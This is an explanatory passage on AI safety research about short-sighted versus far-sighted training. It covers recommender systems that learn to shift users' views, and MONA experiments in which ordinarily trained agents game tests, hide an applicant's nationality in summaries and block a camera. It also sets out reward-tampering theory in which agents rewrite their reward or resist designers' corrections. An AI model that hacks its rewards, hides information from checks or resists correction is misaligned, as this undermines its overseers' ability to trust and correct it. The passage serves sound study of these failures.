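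The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did at the previous step:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by ½ and raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −½. The discount factor is zero, so the agent is supposed to maximize only the current step's reward, which means defecting. The test checks whether a learner gives up reward now to get more later, and a learner that defects passes.

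Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests and almost never showed the long-term behaviour. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a tuning method that trains many learners in parallel for an interval of $T$ steps, scores each one, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still used the same one-step objective, but with large populations, the learners often failed both tests.

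### Why selecting the best learners changes the horizon

In population-based training, each learner adjusts itself in an inner loop, and an outer loop chooses which learners to copy. In these tests, the outer loop scored a learner only on the last step of each interval. The reward on that step depends on the previous action, so this score favours past cooperation even though it also looks short-sighted. A learner that has been cooperating ends the interval with 0, while one that has been defecting ends with −½. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator's current behaviour along with its learning rate.

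A large population makes it more likely that at least one learner will cooperate by chance, and short intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy that learner. Krueger and colleagues found higher failure rates in both cases.

To check that the cause was not specific to population-based training, they replaced the outer loop with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. This outer loop maximised total reward over the last $T$ steps and produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than one, as the explanation predicts.

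But population-based training failed even when $T=1$, so a longer horizon can't fully explain the failure. The outer loop can also exploit a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is now receiving the benefit.

Suppose five learners are all cooperating and earning 0, and one of them switches to defecting. It earns ½ at that step because it cooperated on the previous one, so the outer loop replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. The copy also earns ½ once, while the original defector drops to −½. From the next step both earn −½ because neither has recent cooperation left to benefit from. That is less than the cooperators' 0, so the outer loop begins replacing them. If nothing else changes, all five are cooperating again by the sixth step.

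### How Q-learning can fail without an outer loop

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, so the agent kept only a running average of immediate reward for each action. It chose an action at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the one with the higher average.

If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that repeats one action for long stretches mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −½. Cooperation then has the higher average reward, even though defecting earns more at any single step.

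This can keep the agent cooperating indefinitely. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional exploratory defections usually earn ½, so the average for defection rises. Once that average overtakes the one for cooperation, the agent starts defecting repeatedly. Only the first defection earns ½ and the rest earn −½, so the average for defection falls and the agent returns to cooperating. Both averages hovered around −0.07 in the runs that failed, but settled near −0.45 for defection and −0.92 for cooperation in the runs that passed.

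Ten of 30 runs failed, and failures persisted when the researchers extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, the researchers started all 30 runs by giving the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection, for a reward of −½, and setting its previous action to "cooperate". Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. One-step Q-learning is therefore not guaranteed to ignore later effects, but the one-third failure rate is not an estimate of how often such systems would fail in ordinary use.

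### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They train $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner cooperates in copy 3, the next learner to arrive there gets the extra point. The cooperator has given up ½ a point to help a competitor, so the outer loop is less likely to copy it. Moving also breaks the correlation between a learner's present action and the previous action in its current copy.

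The method requires more learners than steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to benefit from its own earlier actions before the outer loop acts. It also requires that the copies don't affect one another. In both unit tests, it reduced the long-term behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learner ended up mostly cooperating. It worked least well with ten learners and an interval of one step, where they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

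It did not work in a simulated news recommender. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click and puts one in the top position. Seeing that article makes users of that type more interested in its topic, which imitates the finding that repeated claims seem truer. Seeing it also changes how often they return, depending on how much the topic interests them. The recommender can therefore change both its users' interests and the mix of user types who visit.

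The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selected on accuracy every ten steps, and 20 matched trials without it. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but users' interests drifted sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience. Above 60% accuracy, these recommenders caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained without it, so better prediction alone does not explain the extra drift. Below 60% they caused less, perhaps because a recommender has to predict fairly well before it can benefit from the shift.

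Context swapping barely affected this drift, and without population-based training its main effect was to slow learning. The copies of the audience gradually become different from one another, so a recommender that has adapted to one may be wrong for the next. Real audiences would probably cause the same difficulty. (Farquhar and colleagues have tried a different remedy in this simulation, one that changes the objective.)

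The simulation shows that selection can increase drift, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is on a real platform. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, and the result held only when the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

Few developers use population-based training on live audiences, but many do something like it by hand. A company might run two one-step recommenders for a month and keep the one with more total engagement. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on why an AI system might come to care about the long term, describes such tuning as a weak outer loop. Engineers compare far fewer candidates than an automated method does, and the essay leaves open whether this selection is strong enough to matter.

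### Retraining on a long-term measure

Unlike the learners discussed so far, whose objectives each covered one step, systems also commonly make one choice at a time while maximising a number that covers a longer period. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how long the user was predicted to keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining can make such a system behave like one that plans for the whole session, even though it looks short-sighted because it picks the highest-scoring item each time without planning a sequence.

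Suppose a predictor $\hat Q_i(s,a)$ estimates the long-term measure, such as viewing time for the rest of the session, if a user in situation $s$ sees item $a$. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Show each user the item with the highest estimate, $\pi_i(s)=\arg\max_a \hat Q_i(s,a)$.
2. Record what the long-term measure turned out to be.
3. Train the predictor further on these records to get $\hat Q_{i+1}$.

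How long someone keeps watching depends on the next video and also on everything the system shows afterwards. The new predictor therefore estimates

$$Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{H-1} r_k \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \text{then follow } \pi_i\right]$$

where $r_k$ is the engagement at step $k$ and the session ends after $H$ steps. This is the value that reinforcement learning uses to plan ahead. Choosing the item with the highest such value is called policy improvement, and estimating the values again under the new policy is called policy evaluation. Alternating between them is policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP.

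Policy iteration works because the old policy's own choice is among the options, so choosing the best-scoring item once and then returning to the old policy can't do worse than following the old policy throughout. The same holds at every later step, so making the new choice every time is at least as good as the old policy from every situation. If there are finitely many situations and items, policy iteration eventually reaches a policy that no other policy can beat.

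Bob's case shows how this can produce influence that no single round would have chosen. Suppose sessions last three steps, and the long-term measure is real-time reward for the rest of the session. The system starts by doing nothing, apart from a few random trials that give the predictor data on the alternative. These are the correct predictions at the first step of a session:

| Policy that produced the data | Natural Bob: do nothing | Natural Bob: show theories | Influenced Bob: do nothing | Influenced Bob: show theories |
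|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | −190 | −80 | 10 |
| After one retraining | 30 | 100 | −80 | 300 |

After the first retraining, the system still leaves natural Bob alone, since 30 is more than −190, but it now keeps showing conspiracy theories to anyone who is already influenced. So when a random trial in the next round shows natural Bob a conspiracy theory, he becomes influenced, the system shows him more, and the session total is 100. After the second retraining, the system therefore influences natural Bob deliberately, in the sense that it picks the action because of its predicted total. It has found the best three-step policy without ever comparing sequences of actions. A system trained only on the next step's reward would have left him alone.

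Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender may be best thought of as the longest horizon among the measures it optimises. If it predicts viewing time for the session, it can learn to influence people in ways that increase viewing within that session, and if it predicts whether someone will still be a user next year, it can in principle learn influence that works much more slowly. This complicates their description of most deployed recommenders as optimising one step at a time, because such a recommender may use a score that covers far more than one step.

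The argument holds only if predictions are accurate, including for items the system rarely shows, and users respond in much the same way from one round to the next. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates are hard to get and that real platforms keep changing. Many platforms also filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. Old records can also cause problems, because they show what happened under earlier policies. The guarantee fits a session with a fixed end better than a moving window such as "the next seven days", because an item that is best for today's window may be worse for yesterday's.

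Two papers on recommender systems describe the same method but stop after one round. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) estimates the long-term effect of briefly departing from the existing policy, then updates the policy once. It notes that repeating the update separately for each part of the policy would in theory reach the optimum, but aims only for the substantial improvement from a single update. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise shifts recommendations towards items with higher long-term value instead of searching for the best policy. In Bob's case, stopping after one update would have protected natural Bob but not influenced Bob. Stopping early gives less protection if the existing policy is already the product of many earlier rounds.

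### Short-sighted training and short-sighted goals

A model trained only on immediate rewards may still care about later results. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which concerns how developers reward a model, from myopic cognition, which concerns how the model makes decisions. In online debates, supporters of short-horizon training have largely conceded that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. They defend short-horizon training mainly on other grounds, such as the claim that people can judge single actions more safely than they can specify a long-term reward.

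Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives an example in which training may not determine whether a model is short-sighted. A language model takes many actions and receives a single, undiscounted reward at the end. Training might produce a model that tries to maximise reward for the whole episode, or one that tries to maximise only the return credited to its current action. The two quantities are equal here, so both models behave identically in training. They could behave differently if a later task rewarded each action separately. An episode can also span several conversations, because Redwood Research defines it as all the actions that share a reward.

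A model that cares only about the present can still act for the future if it reasons about other copies of itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from it in the next episode. An agent that cares only about this episode should press the button, unless it reasons that earlier versions of itself think the same way. In that case, if it presses, they probably did too, and it has already lost 10 points. By that reasoning, it ends up with −9 points if it presses and 0 if it doesn't. Uncertainty about the current step can have a similar effect. If the button instead harms every agent after step 1,000, an agent expects to lose by pressing if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step.

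The first argument resembles what happened to the Q-learner, which treated its present action as a sign of its previous one without any reasoning. But *Non-myopia stories* points out that training on immediate reward should usually discourage this reasoning, since the agent gives up a point each time it refrains. The reasoning is more of a concern after training stops, or when an outer loop selects whole policies.

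Language models show how much depends on the meaning of "short-sighted". Their initial training rewards them for predicting the next token of existing text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three properties:

- A model may ignore the future when it reasons. Language models don't, because predicting the next move in a chess game can require working out the moves that follow.
- A model may give no weight to later predictions. Language models don't fit this either, because training also adjusts their early computations to help with later tokens. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts retrieving the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is".
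- A model may ignore the effects of its own outputs. Training on existing human text does encourage this, because a prediction can't change the text that comes next.

The last property matters most for influence, and it is less likely to hold when models train on text that they produced or affected. Their outputs can then change their later training data, as a recommender's choices do. The essay also reports informal experiments in which researchers prevented training from adjusting early computations to help with later tokens. This reduced performance only slightly in a model with 117 million parameters, but the loss grew with model size, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers published no figures, so this is weak evidence that larger models would be noticeably less capable if made short-sighted in this way.

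More recent experiments test what reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue, though not how far ahead it looks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded a particular coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. A model that optimized only for the user's approval should use the user's preferred style in both cases.

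Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often than earlier ones, while their responses to the other authorities changed much less. A late checkpoint's honesty also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means. This is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about what earns reward, not only reinforce particular habits. Such a model could respond to an opportunity for influence that never came up in training if it believed that influence would be rewarded. But no task in the experiment made the model choose between reward now and more reward later, so the results fit either a short-sighted or a far-sighted reward-seeker.

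The prisoner's dilemma test addresses that choice more directly, and *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes using it on language models. The results would be harder to interpret than those from the original learners. A language model is trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, and may cooperate because people often recommend cooperating, whether or not its training ever rewarded giving something up now for a later gain.

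## Training for one step at a time with far-sighted approval

A longer horizon can discourage clickbait, but it also lets a system gain from changing the people who rate it. In *MONA*, researchers at Google DeepMind try to get useful long-term behaviour without the longer horizon.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains an agent by crediting each action only with the reward from its own step. That reward includes approval from an evaluator, called the overseer, for actions that seem likely to be useful later. The overseer gives this approval without seeing how the plan turns out.

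The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that the designer would not want if they understood it. A hack is "multi-step" if at least two of its steps were needed to earn the reward. For example, making users easier to please in March to get better ratings in April is a multi-step hack if the designer would object to it.

### The gradient that disappears

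Let $r^I_t$ be the immediate reward at step $t$ and $r^A_t$ the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these rewards chooses the action at step $t$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{H-1}\left(r^I_k+r^A_k\right)\right]$$

MONA keeps only the term for the present step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r^I_t+r^A_t\right]$$

Suppose a tutoring program gives a pupil two lessons, the pupil rates each one, and a teacher acts as overseer. The numbers are invented.

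| First lesson | Pupil's rating | Teacher's approval | Pupil's rating of lesson two | MONA's reward for lesson one | Ordinary total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult groundwork | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Entertaining video | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| A lesson that leaves the pupil craving praise | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

A single-step system without approval would show the video. Ordinary training favours the third lesson, because a pupil who craves praise gives 10 to a second lesson full of praise. MONA favours the groundwork as long as the teacher sees no reason to give the third lesson extra credit, even if the teacher doesn't recognise that lesson as manipulative.

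Many training methods make an action more likely in proportion to the reward they credit to it. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the directions of change that make the first and second actions more likely, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards at the two steps, including approval. The average updates are

$$\text{ordinary: }\;\mathbb{E}\left[g_1(r_1+r_2)+g_2r_2\right]\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: }\;\mathbb{E}\left[g_1r_1+g_2r_2\right]$$

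MONA omits the term $g_1r_2$, which in ordinary training credits the first lesson with the 10 that the pupil gives afterwards. MONA still uses that 10 to train what the program does in the second lesson, so the program learns to please whichever pupil it meets then, but it gains nothing by using the first lesson to influence which pupil that is. The change is easy to implement. The researchers cut each recorded episode into single steps and then apply the usual update.

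### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it, instead of the action that leads to the most highly rated outcome. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains that an agent that maximises a person's eventual verdict can gain by brainwashing that person. But a plan to brainwash them will usually score badly if the person as they are now judges it.

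The essay also describes two obstacles. No person can inspect the millions of plans a working agent would consider, so developers need a model trained to imitate the overseer, and that model may be wrong. The overseer's knowledge also limits the agent, because a person can't assess a plan that relies on unfamiliar concepts.

In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, said that its contribution was to formulate existing ideas in a specific way that developers could apply to language-model agents. Process supervision, a related method, also scores individual steps, but developers who use it now typically train on the sum of those scores, so the gradient for an earlier step still depends on later scores, which MONA prevents.

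### How much foresight the overseer can supply

An overseer's foresight can replace much of the agent's. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would collect if they took over afterwards. *MONA* proves that the trained agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state, because choosing the best action under these values is one round of the policy iteration described earlier. As an everyday version of the argument, Lindner told Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself.

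The paper also proves that if approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy as good as any that ordinary training could find. But when the reward is flawed, the best policy for it may be a reward hack, and an overseer who accurately predicted that reward would teach MONA the same hack. The safety benefit therefore depends on the overseer approving of what seems good to them rather than forecasting the measured reward.

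### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. They gave both methods the same rewards in the main comparisons, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Unwanted multi-step strategy | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write thorough tests, then code that solves the problem | Write tests that are correct but too easy, then code that merely passes them | High measured reward, poor results on separate tests | Lower measured reward, better results on separate tests |
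| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary and use it to decide | Scores higher than is possible without nationality | Scores about as high as is possible without nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole | Interfere with the camera that watches the hole, then push in two | Learns the unwanted strategy | Learns the intended behaviour |

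The first two environments have two steps each and use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the coding task, the agent wrote tests and then code. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the agent then earned reward when its code passed them. The agent was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They ran each method ten times.

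Filan asked why MONA avoids easy tests, since a correct easy test should score as well as a correct thorough one. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the model scoring the tests gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He argued that a human overseer would also find trivial tests odd. The researchers did not run a version in which only correctness counted. The experiment shows that removing the later reward was enough to prevent easy tests with this overseer, but not what MONA would do if the overseer rated easy and thorough tests equally.

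In the loan data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Decisions earned 1 if correct and −1 if not, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most about 0.4. To check which information the agents were using, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

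The ordinary agent hid nationality in the summaries, but not because a monitor penalised any reference to it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that it rewarded such references, and the agent still hid nationality. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this shaped the strategies it tried.

Camera Dropbox is a 4×4 grid in which an episode can last 50 steps. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole, and the camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The researchers computed approval from a policy that did the task properly, then added varying amounts of random error. The agent hacked more often as they lengthened the horizon, but it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all when the approval was less accurate. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance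 without hacking.

In another experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always hacked. The policy unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as MONA needed when starting from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't just steer the agent away from trying the hack.

A fourth environment produced no useful comparison. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried colluding but always went back to bidding normally, as they did under MONA.

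### Approval that depends on outcomes

An obvious way to improve an overseer's foresight is to check what an action leads to, but hacking returned when the researchers tried this with the loans. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision became the approval. The agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later step, but it could learn which summaries swayed the frozen copy.

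*MONA* ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts whether an action would help if they finished the task themselves. This is restrictive, so *MONA* suggests it will often be better to predict how useful the action is if the agent continues. A prediction market is riskier because its traders might notice that a summary secretly contains the nationality and forecast a high reward without reporting the problem. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer watches the whole episode and passes the final reward back to each action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

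In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval that a simple classifier had learned from examples. Heath first confirmed the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA from the released results, without repeating the full training. The ordinarily trained agent hacked in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. With the best learned approval, the agent also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

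This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that usually fails at its task has few chances to exploit it. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

### The cost in performance

MONA almost always gets less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximise the total. This can be an advantage when the measure is wrong, as in the coding task. But even with an accurate measure, MONA may miss excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

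Filan doubted that this move shows the limit, since Lee and the commentators took it seriously as soon as they saw it. He thought some of AI's new opening moves were better examples, because people understand them only after playing out perhaps ten more moves. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. This would show how much performance is lost by training on approval, in a game where nobody disputes what winning means.

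Lengthening the horizon can recover some performance, but the effect is not always gradual. *MONA* gives a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. For step size, Lindner recommended the largest step within which the system can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from.

In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacks. They proposed it for more capable systems whose hacks people might not notice.

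### When the overseer must judge a changing person

None of these environments includes a person whose preferences can change. Heath suggests testing the method on recommender systems, and expects the hard part to be getting approval that reflects what users value instead of how much they engage.

The difficulty is the same blank as before. If approval estimates the value of later steps, the overseer has to decide whose scores to use:

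$$r^A_t=\text{the overseer's estimate of }\sum_{k=t+1}^{H-1}R_{?}(k)$$

Suppose natural Bob has three steps left, and the overseer's approval is a forecast of the best total score he could get from the last two. Showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100 now. If the overseer uses the scores of the Bob this would create, the approval is 200. The total of 100 beats the 30 for doing nothing, so the MONA-trained agent influences him even though each update covers only one step. If the overseer uses natural Bob's scores, the approval is only 20 and the total is −80, so the agent does not influence him.

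In the clickbait example, the overseer needs to make the opposite choice and count the reader's later scores. Suppose a piece of news scores 4 now and clickbait scores 5, and the overseer expects two more pieces of ordinary news to follow. Those two are worth a total of 8 to a trusting reader and 2 to a disillusioned one. With the reader's later scores, news now beats clickbait by 12 to 7. If the overseer uses only the trusting reader's scores, the later pieces add 8 either way, and clickbait wins by 13 to 12.

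A thoughtful overseer can both count the disillusioned reader's complaints and ignore influenced Bob's enthusiasm, which no fixed subscript does here. This is an advantage over adjusting the horizon, but it depends on the overseer's judgement about which changes are legitimate, and MONA passes on that judgement whether it is good or bad. Suppose the tutoring program could introduce music to a pupil who plans to study medicine, and the pupil would come to love it. If the teacher approves only of lessons that serve the medical ambition, the program has no reason to introduce music and may have a reason to keep the pupil away from it, in which case the teacher's approval would contribute to reward lock-in.

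### Persuading the overseer within one step

MONA removes the agent's incentive to shape the overseer's later judgements, but not its incentive to win approval for the current action. *MONA* says the method can't solve sycophancy, which can occur in a single reply. The agent still has an incentive to win approval for that reply when the overseer rates it after reading it.

Asking for approval beforehand helps only partly. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system plans a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer who reads the propaganda may come to agree with it and approve, but one who doesn't read it is less able to predict the novel's effects. Anything the overseer learns about an action changes their state of mind a little, so their approval can't be completely separated from the action's influence on them. If they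 reject whatever they can't assess, the system can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

An overseer can also go wrong while imagining the future. Filan described an AI chemist that accidentally makes something slightly mood-altering. The overseer imagines taking it, predicts that they would then be pleased with the AI, and approves now for that reason. Slightly stronger versions would earn slightly more approval. Filan observed that overseers are at risk only if they foresee the later reward but miss what is wrong with it, so an overseer who doesn't foresee the reward is safe.

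Lindner could not rule the story out, but thought this combination unlikely unless the overseer relied on something like a prediction market. He added that someone who sees the drugged future in a forecast should be more sceptical than someone who has already taken the drug. That is a good reason to prefer approval in advance to a rating at the end.

His broader reply to Ngo was that training may never find a harmful plan, even if that plan is the best policy under MONA. Training improves the agent through small changes, and the opening moves of a hack usually look odd and earn less approval than honest work. This argument is more convincing for a blocked camera than for gradual influence on people. The viewer who moved to slightly stronger political videos each time liked every step, and an overseer whose tastes shifted with the viewer's might approve of every step too.

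The MONA paper also warns that the method removes an incentive to plan for later rewards but does not guarantee that a model will avoid long-term plans. A model may pursue one because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training, and selection or retraining outside the step-by-step updates can let later rewards influence it again.

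## Agents that judge the future by the reward they hold now

MONA stops later rewards from counting towards an earlier action. An older approach counts them but calculates them with the agent's current reward function, so the agent can plan many steps ahead and still gain nothing by acquiring an easier goal. Researchers developed it for agents that can change their own reward function, either by editing their code or by avoiding correction from their developers. Here $\theta_t$ is the agent's own rule at step $t$.

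### Three ways to score a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, with every action, makes a move in the world and chooses its reward function for the next step. It can choose any function each time. Real systems have less freedom than this, but a design that keeps its goal under these conditions should also keep it when it has fewer opportunities to change it. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

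They compare three designs. A hedonistic agent scores each step by whatever reward function it will hold once that step is over:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}R_{\theta_{k+1}}(k)\right]$$

An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both score every step by the function they hold now:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}R_{\theta_t}(k)\right]$$

The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose every later action, whereas the realistic agent predicts that each later action will come from the policy it has at that time. The realistic agent therefore foresees that a new goal would change its behaviour.

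The paper's example is a chess program that earns reward by winning. A bug in its text interface lets it enter a command that replaces its reward function with one that always returns 1. To use invented numbers, suppose three games remain, the program wins 60% of games when it tries, and future rewards are not discounted. It can enter the command during the first game and still play that game properly. After that game, every move earns the same reward, so it plays carelessly and wins 10% of the time.

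| Design | Keeps its goal | Switches to the easy goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.8 | 3 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 1.8 | 1.8 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 1.8 | 0.8 | Keeps its goal |

The realistic agent correctly values switching at 0.8 by the original function, counting 0.6 for the first game and 0.1 for each of the others. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee the decline because it expects to keep playing well.

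The hedonistic agent scores even the first game by the new function, since it holds that function when the game ends. Nadia's rating of the chatbot had the same timing. Switching would still score higher with only one game left, 1 to 0.6, so a shorter horizon would not stop the agent from switching.

### What the theorems prove

All three theorems assume that the agent's beliefs and reward functions depend only on what happens in the world, not on which modifications the agent has made. A reward function therefore cannot include a bonus for staying unmodified or a penalty for changing.

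By Theorem 14, always installing the constant function is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent, because no reward can exceed 1 and this policy collects 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This doesn't mean that every optimal policy involves a switch, since a program that already earned 1 at every step would have nothing to gain. But if no policy that keeps the original goal achieves that, every optimal policy must change the goal in some way. Everitt and colleagues worry most that the agent would then care only about surviving to keep collecting its reward, which could make it hard to stop. They also say it might not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open which outcome to expect.

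According to Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in one self-modification, provided that the available policies don't take past modifications into account. The agent therefore has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. One of the paper's examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

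Theorem 16 shows that if the initial policy is optimal for a realistic agent, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original reward function. For the proof, suppose the agent could install a new policy that would act worse, by the original function, after some observation. Keeping the old policy would do at least as well after every observation and better after that one. Since the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, keeping the old policy has a higher expected total reward, so an optimal agent doesn't install the new one. The same reasoning then applies at the next step.

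Theorem 16 improves on a 2012 result by Bill Hibbard, who showed only that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. Hibbard's result gives little protection, since it holds even for the ignorant agent. Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily. It still permits harmless changes, such as rewriting code to run faster.

The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy might act badly in a situation that should never arise. It also covers only changes to the reward function, so the chess program might keep its goal but alter the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

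The more serious limitation is that a realistic agent protects its original reward function even if that function is flawed. Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist designers who try to correct a mistake. They don't prove this, because in their model only the agent can change its reward function, but the reasoning behind Theorem 16 extends easily to changes made by designers. If the designers meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, through updates to its reward function, it would have reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It might also stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers the total reward it expects.

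### Foreseeing a change of mind or ignoring it

The later paper *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019) adds the designers to the model. It separates the intended reward function, which describes the task the designers have in mind, from the implemented one, which produces the agent's reward. An agent tampers with the implemented function if it influences that function in a way the designers were counting on it not to, for instance by editing the code or avoiding their feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward this, because its objective is the sum of whatever rewards the agent receives.

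Their remedy is current-reward evaluation, which they call "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function). They credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with perhaps the earliest version, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary agent maximises real-time reward, while a current-reward agent scores its whole plan by $\theta_t$, which is already fixed when it acts. This requires a model of the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that simulates the states each policy would lead to and scores them with "the current or initial reward function".

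The agent scores the future with its current reward function, but it also has to predict its own later actions, and its reward function may have changed by then. This can make the agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it later abandons a plan it once considered best. The 2021 paper describes two ways of handling this.

A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) is the same as the realistic agent. It predicts that its later actions will serve its later reward functions, and it plans by backward induction. It first works out which action it would take at the last step, for every situation and reward function it might have then. It then moves back one step, treats those last actions as fixed, and continues until it reaches the present.

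A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions, so it doesn't have to predict future reward functions. If it makes a new plan at each step, it is replanning by current-reward evaluation, the procedure that served whatever preferences Bob had at the time. Carroll and colleagues cite this work as an example of initial reward, which is accurate for any single plan but not for an agent that keeps replanning.

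The TI-ignoring agent makes the same calculation as the ignorant agent. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues treated the agent's indifference to modification as a danger because it might damage itself. By 2021 they also saw an advantage, since an agent indifferent to changes in its goal has no reason to resist a correction.

### Rocks and diamonds

A small grid world shows the difference. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

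$$\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal})$$

The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the function to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. This square lies on the direct route, but the agent can walk around it. The agent can also tamper with the function by stepping on either of two other squares. One flips the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1, and the other does the same for rocks.

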